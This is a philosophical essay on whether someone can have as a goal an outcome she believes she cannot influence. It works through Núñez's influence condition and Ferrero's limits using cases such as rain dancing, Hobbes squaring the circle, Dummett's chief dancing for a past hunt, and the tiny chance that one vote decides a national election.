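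Philip Pettit, in *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004), describes a more active kind of hope. Someone who hopes in this way acts as if the outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening, so that she does not lose heart. A patient with a poor prognosis who hopes this way might follow a demanding course of exercises. If the exercises could help, her recovery is also her goal. But a couple might also plan an outdoor wedding as if the day were sure to be dry. Their hope guides much of what they do, from the choice of garden to the bride's shoes, but a dry day is not their goal, because they do none of these things to prevent rain.

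In *The Nature of Hope* (2009), Ariel Meirav argues that the usual definition of hope leaves something out, because two people can want the same thing equally and agree on its chances while one hopes and the other despairs. He thinks they differ in their attitude to a factor outside their control that the outcome depends on, such as nature, luck or God. The hopeful person sees this factor as good. This fits the couple, who have left the weather to nature. It also fits people who have done all they can for a goal and must leave the rest to something else.

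### Taking an umbrella

The wedding couple and the patient show that a state of affairs can guide someone's conduct in two ways. People can try to bring it about, as the patient does, or they can adapt to it, as a woman does when she takes an umbrella because she expects rain. She has the rain in mind, checks the sky and changes her plans if the clouds clear. She may even want rain for her garden, but rain is not her goal in taking the umbrella.

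As in the fixed-outcome test, we can usually tell the two apart by supposing that the state of affairs is certain to happen anyway. The woman would then have even more reason to take her umbrella, but someone who wants a friend to come on Friday would have less reason to ask him.

People can also replace a wish about the weather with a goal they can pursue. A woman who wants to sit in the sun might hear that it is cloudy at home but bright on the coast, and catch a train there. She takes the weather as given and pursues her goal of being in the sunshine by changing where she is.

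### Why a sunny day cannot be a goal

Núñez uses the weather to argue for a limit on what people can intend. He starts from the idea that intentions control conduct, whereas desires only sometimes influence it. Suppose you very much want today to be sunny, but believe that nothing you do, or could do, would affect the chances of sunshine. He argues that your desire then can't affect your thought and action the way an intention would.

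If you intended an end, you would be disposed to look for means to it and take them. But you believe that nothing you could do, or stop doing, would make sunshine more likely, so you have no means to look for.

You would also tend to rule out other goals that would get in the way. Núñez doesn't remind his friend about the debt, because that might keep the friend away on Friday. But you don't think anything you do today would keep the sun away, so you have no reason to give up other plans for its sake.

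Finally, with a goal, you would be ready to intervene if things started to go wrong. The driver coasting downhill watches the road because he may have to steer. You might look out of the window every five minutes to check the weather, but you don't believe a change in it could ever require you to act.

Núñez concludes that you could not have the dispositions that make up an intention with sunshine as their goal. This leads him to the influence condition: nobody can intend an end if she believes that she cannot affect its chances at all. He calls the condition plausible but does not claim to have proved it. It is much weaker than the control condition. A chess player who expects to lose can still meet it, because he thinks that playing well improves his chances.

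The influence condition is also weaker than what many earlier philosophers required. Seebaß, Schmitz and Gollwitzer, in *Introduction*, a survey of work on intention, report that Hobbes and many others took willing something to imply trying to achieve it. Others, including Locke, Reid, Brentano and Russell, required at least a conviction that one's own actions can or will achieve it, directly or indirectly. The influence condition requires no conviction and excludes only people who believe they have no influence, so an infant who has never thought about her influence can still intend to reach a toy.

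The argument is about intentions, but most of it applies to goals too. Only intentions have to rule out conflicting ends, since Velleman's academic can pursue two posts that she can't hold together. But even a simple goal has to guide your choice of steps and your response to setbacks. If you believe that no step would help and no response is possible, sunshine can't be a goal that guides you in either way.

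You may be ready to press a button that cleared the clouds if you found one, but that doesn't make sunshine your goal. Almost anyone who wants a sunny day would press it, including people who haven't thought about it at all. If you started to look for such a button, perhaps by ringing companies that seed clouds, you would no longer be sure that you had no influence over the weather. Sunshine would then be your goal, although probably not a sensible one.

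### Comparing the limits

Ferrero suggests two other limits without choosing between them. The weaker is that a goal must be attainable in principle. The stricter is that the goal's connection with the exercise of the agent's powers must not be "too thin and fragile". A third possible limit is that a person cannot have a goal she believes to be impossible. The table compares these three limits and the influence condition across seven cases.

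| The agent and the desired outcome | Does the agent think it possible? | Could it in fact come about? | Does it in fact depend on what the agent does? | Does the agent think that he or she can affect its chances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fan watching at home wants her team to win | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A voter wants her candidate to win a national election | Yes | Yes | Very slightly | Yes, very slightly |
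| A mason in 1248 wants Cologne Cathedral to be finished | Yes | Yes | Yes, by way of many later builders | Yes |
| A believer dances for rain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thomas Hobbes wants to square the circle | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A woman pushes a real door that she is certain is only painted on the wall | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chief dances so that his men will have been brave on a hunt that is already over | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

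A fan watching a match on television is in the same position as Aristotle's spectator. She may shout advice at the screen, but she knows that the players can't hear her, so she is expressing what she wants rather than trying to bring it about. But another fan may say that her lucky scarf makes no difference and still refuse to watch without it. If she would run home from the shops to fetch it before a penalty shoot-out, she probably believes, at least faintly, that she can influence the result, and to that extent her team's victory guides what she does.

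Hobbes is a problem for the requirement that goals be attainable in principle. From the 1650s he published repeated attempts to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this cannot be done. But squaring the circle was still Hobbes's goal and not only his wish, because he drew figures, defended them against mathematicians and produced new ones in order to achieve it.

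The requirement makes better sense as part of Ferrero's condition of constitutive success, which concerns the goals a person should have. On this reading, Hobbes had a goal that he would have been right to give up. Similarly, a false belief is incorrect but is still a belief.

The rain dancer also shows why the limit should depend on what the agent believes. She has no more influence over the weather than the picnickers do. But if she thinks that dancing brings rain, she can dance longer when the sky stays clear, ask her neighbours to join in and stop when the first drops fall. Her desire for rain guides these actions, whereas a desire for sunshine can't guide someone in this way if she thinks she can't affect the weather.

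Rain is the dancer's goal only if she dances in order to bring it, and others who take part in a rain ceremony may not be doing that. In his remarks on James Frazer's *The Golden Bough*, Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that people appealed to a rain-king when the rainy season was coming. He suggested that if they had really thought the king could make rain, they would have asked during the dry months. Perhaps they were celebrating or welcoming the rain.

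### Attempting the impossible

The woman with the painted door has the opposite problem. She could easily open the door, but she is certain it is only a picture. Her friend insists that she try, so she pushes, and to her astonishment it opens. Was the door's opening her goal?

Irving Thalberg discussed the general question in *Intending the Impossible* (1962). In two papers from the 1990s, Ludwig argued that a person can intend to do something even if she believes she has no chance of doing it. If he is right, neither the influence condition nor the requirement that the person think the goal possible holds for every intention. The woman's behaviour gives his view some support. She pushes where the handle appears to be, as hard as she would push a real door, and someone watching would say she was trying to open it.

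Fred Adams objected to Ludwig's view by asking what would make an action an attempt at one impossible thing rather than another. If trying doesn't require believing that one has some chance of success, it is unclear why somebody could not try to fly across the Atlantic by typing. A possible answer is that pushing is an ordinary way to open doors, while typing isn't an ordinary way to fly. That explains why the woman's push is an attempt to open the door, even though she doesn't expect it to work.

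But the answer doesn't show that the door's opening is her goal. She may be pushing as someone would to open a door, but only to win the argument by showing her friend that the door is a picture. If so, she will be pleased when nothing moves and will not look for a better place to push.

Suppose instead that the building is on fire, she sees no other way out, and she badly wants the door to open. She pushes the painted door, then kicks it, then throws a chair at it. Its opening is now clearly her goal, but we can no longer be sure that she is *certain* it is a picture. Desperate people often act on chances they would otherwise dismiss. The more she behaves like someone pursuing the goal, the harder it is to believe that she sees no chance of reaching it.

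This makes the influence condition difficult to refute with examples, which should make us a little suspicious of it. Perhaps someone could make a single sincere attempt while certain of failure. It is much harder to imagine her pursuing the goal for a week, choosing between methods and correcting mistakes, while certain throughout that no method was better than doing nothing. The influence condition is therefore more secure for goals that people pursue over time than for single attempts.

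### A cathedral and six centuries

If Ferrero's stricter limit ruled out anything that an agent could reach only through a long and unreliable series of events, it would rule out the mason's goal, because the connection between his work and the finished cathedral was very fragile. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248. Work stopped in the sixteenth century, and the building stood unfinished for about three hundred years. Builders completed it in 1880, following a medieval drawing of the west front whose two halves had turned up separately in Darmstadt and Paris in the 1810s.

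Yet the goal of a finished cathedral could easily guide a mason's work in 1248. He would cut stones for an enormous choir, although he could have worked on a parish church and lived to see it finished. He would also have a reason to train apprentices and keep the drawings dry. He could see progress, even though he knew he would die before the cathedral was complete.

The mason's executive success is harder to judge than his goal. The nineteenth-century builders completed a church he had helped to begin and followed part of the original design, so his work contributed in roughly the way he meant it to. But if everything he built had collapsed in 1300 and strangers had later put up a similar cathedral on the site, his goal might have come about without any success on his part. A fragile connection makes this sort of failure more likely, which gives the mason good reason to worry about his goal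 but does not turn the goal into a wish.

### Dancing for the past

So far I have taken influence to mean causal influence, in which an action helps to bring about its result. Michael Dummett described a harder case in *Bringing About the Past* (1964). The young men of a tribe must prove their bravery by hunting lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two and travel home for two. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, though by the last two the hunt is over and the men have already been brave or cowardly.

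Suppose we tell the chief that he could save himself two days of dancing, and he replies that the men have usually turned out to be brave when he danced to the end, and often not when he stopped early. Dummett considered testing him by asking him to dance after he had heard a report that the men had been cowards. If he dances and the report is true, the dancing did not work on that occasion. If he finds that he is unable to dance on such occasions, dancing is not fully in his power. He might also decide that the report must be false. Dummett concluded that the chief can't keep believing both that he is able to dance whenever he likes and that he can find out what happened independently of his intention to dance.

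But even a confused belief can give someone a goal, as Hobbes's did. The chief thinks his dancing causes his men to have been brave, so he dances every day until they return. He would stop if he learned that they were safe and had been brave. Their bravery is his goal, although it is in the past and he cannot affect it.

Suppose he accepts that he has no effect on the hunt. He believes that a good harvest makes the young men bold and also gives him the energy to dance for six days, so his dancing is only a *sign* that they have been brave. Two theories of rational choice differ on whether that would be a reason to dance. On evidential decision theory, a person should weigh the outcomes of an act by how likely they are *given that* she performs it. On causal decision theory, she should consider only what the act would bring about.

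Suppose the men have been brave in 90 per cent of the years when the chief danced to the end and in 50 per cent of the other years, and he uses these figures as his probabilities when deciding. Their bravery is worth 100 to him, and two more days of dancing are worth −5. On evidential decision theory, dancing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 and resting is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so he should dance. On causal decision theory, he should rest, because resting leaves him better off by 5 whether or not the men were brave. If they were, he gets 100 by resting and 95 by dancing. If they were not, he gets 0 by resting and −5 by dancing.

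People do sometimes act to produce good signs. In *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984), George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had students keep an arm in painfully cold water, exercise, and then put the arm back in. Between the two trials, they told some students that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told others that such people can bear it for less time. The students' endurance tended to shift in whichever direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart, even though keeping an arm in water could not change the type of heart they had. Most of them denied having tried to change their endurance.

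It sounds odd to call a healthy heart these students' goal. They seem to have wanted reassurance, which they could get by leaving the arm in longer. But someone who accepted evidential decision theory could have a more definite attitude toward a past event. She could look for acts that made it more probable on her evidence, avoid acts that made it less probable, and stay ready to do more. Núñez says that an intention consists of dispositions much like these, except that his depend on what acts cause rather than on what they are evidence for. If a state of mind is an intention because of what it does, as he assumes, it is not obvious why this difference should matter.

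Influence may therefore not have to be causal for a person to *have* a goal. But she needs causal influence to reach the goal by pursuing it, because executive success requires the pursuit to bring the goal about. If the chief's men were brave, his last two days of dancing did not make them so. He can have a past event as his goal only in the way Hobbes had the goal of squaring the circle, as something his efforts could never achieve.

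### One vote in sixty million

Unlike the chief, the voter can affect the result, though her influence is tiny. In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 United States presidential election. They multiplied the probability that the voter's state would be needed for an electoral college win by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The chance was about 1 in 60 million on average, and about 1 in 10 million in a few closely contested states, such as New Mexico.

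Whether so small a chance is worth pursuing depends on the cost of voting and the value of the result. Suppose that an act raises the chance of an outcome by *d* and costs *c*, and that the outcome is worth *V* to the agent. If she cares about nothing else, the act is worth its cost only if:

d × V > c, or equivalently V > c/d

If *d* is 1 in 60 million and voting costs a voter the equivalent of 10 dollars in time and trouble, the right candidate's victory must be worth more than 600 million dollars to her. In New Mexico it would have to be worth more than 100 million dollars. Hardly anyone would personally gain that much. But a voter may care about other people. There were about 300 million Americans in 2008, so 600 million dollars comes to only 2 dollars each, and she might well believe that the better candidate would benefit them by more than that.

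We can use the calculation to determine whether voting is worthwhile, given what the voter values, but not whether the candidate's victory is her goal. Suppose she thinks the victory is worth only 1,000 dollars and spends 10 dollars' worth of time voting to help bring it about. She spends more than the calculation justifies, as people often do in pursuing their goals, but she is still pursuing the victory.

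Many voters have other reasons for going to the polls. A woman might think that voting is her duty, or enjoy meeting her neighbours in the queue. Suppose she learns on the way that her candidate is certain to win whatever she does. She can go home if winning was her only goal, so if she votes anyway, some of her reasons had nothing to do with affecting the result.

Voters may also treat their own votes as signs. In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky described an imaginary election to students. More students said they would vote when told that the result would depend on how many of their own side's supporters turned out than when told it would depend on voters who supported neither side. One vote would have little effect in either case. But in the first case, a student who decided to vote could take her decision as a sign that people like her were doing the same.

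### Poor odds and lost direction

The calculation suggests that "too remote" often just means that the odds are poor. A voter has less influence in a town of ten thousand people than in a club of ten, and less still in the whole United States, so the result has to matter more each time to make voting worthwhile. But her candidate's victory doesn't seem to stop being a goal at any point and become something she only wishes for, because she votes for the same reason in all three elections.

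Psychologists have found something similar about commitment. Seebaß and colleagues describe a model developed by Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer, in which people commit only weakly to a goal they see as hardly feasible. They also describe mental contrasting, an exercise in which someone imagines getting what she wants and then imagines the main obstacle. The exercise strengthens her commitment if she thinks the goal is feasible and helps her give up the goal if she doesn't. Commitment comes in degrees, so these findings do not require a fixed probability below which nothing can be a goal.

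According to Seebaß and colleagues, people driven by a strong fear of failure tend to set themselves either very easy goals or very hard ones, and a very hard goal gives them an excuse if they fail. Some of them may not be trying very hard, but we could hardly say that they set themselves very hard goals if something with a very small chance of success could not be a goal.

Remoteness can also leave a person unable to tell which actions would help. Suppose a mother wants the sun to shine on her daughter's wedding a year from today. She reads about the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who showed that in some systems, including simplified models of the atmosphere, tiny disturbances can grow into large ones. She concludes that almost anything she does now, even opening a window, could affect the weather on the wedding day. So she no longer believes that the weather is independent of her actions,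 but she has no idea whether opening the window would make sunshine more or less likely.

It would be strange to say that reading about Lorenz allows her to have a sunny wedding day as a goal when she could not before. She still has no means to choose, no plans to avoid and no reason to intervene at one moment rather than another. As far as she can tell, nothing she can do changes the chance of sunshine. The influence condition rules out her goal only if "affect its chances" refers to the chances as she can estimate them, and excludes effects she might have without knowing their direction.

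This gives Ferrero's talk of thin and fragile connections a clearer meaning, since a goal has to orient what the agent does. The mason's connection with the finished cathedral was extremely fragile, but he knew that sound foundations would help and bad mortar would not. The voter knows which box to mark. The mother's actions may affect the weather far more than one vote affects an election, but she doesn't know which actions would help.

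A person does not always need to know this at the start, because finding out can be the first step. A chemist looking for a cure may have no idea which of a thousand compounds will work, but she can test them and keep the ones that help, so the cure is her goal from the first test. The mother can't run a similar test, because she can't hold the wedding once with the window open and once with it shut and compare the weather. She can hire a marquee, but that only prepares for rain.
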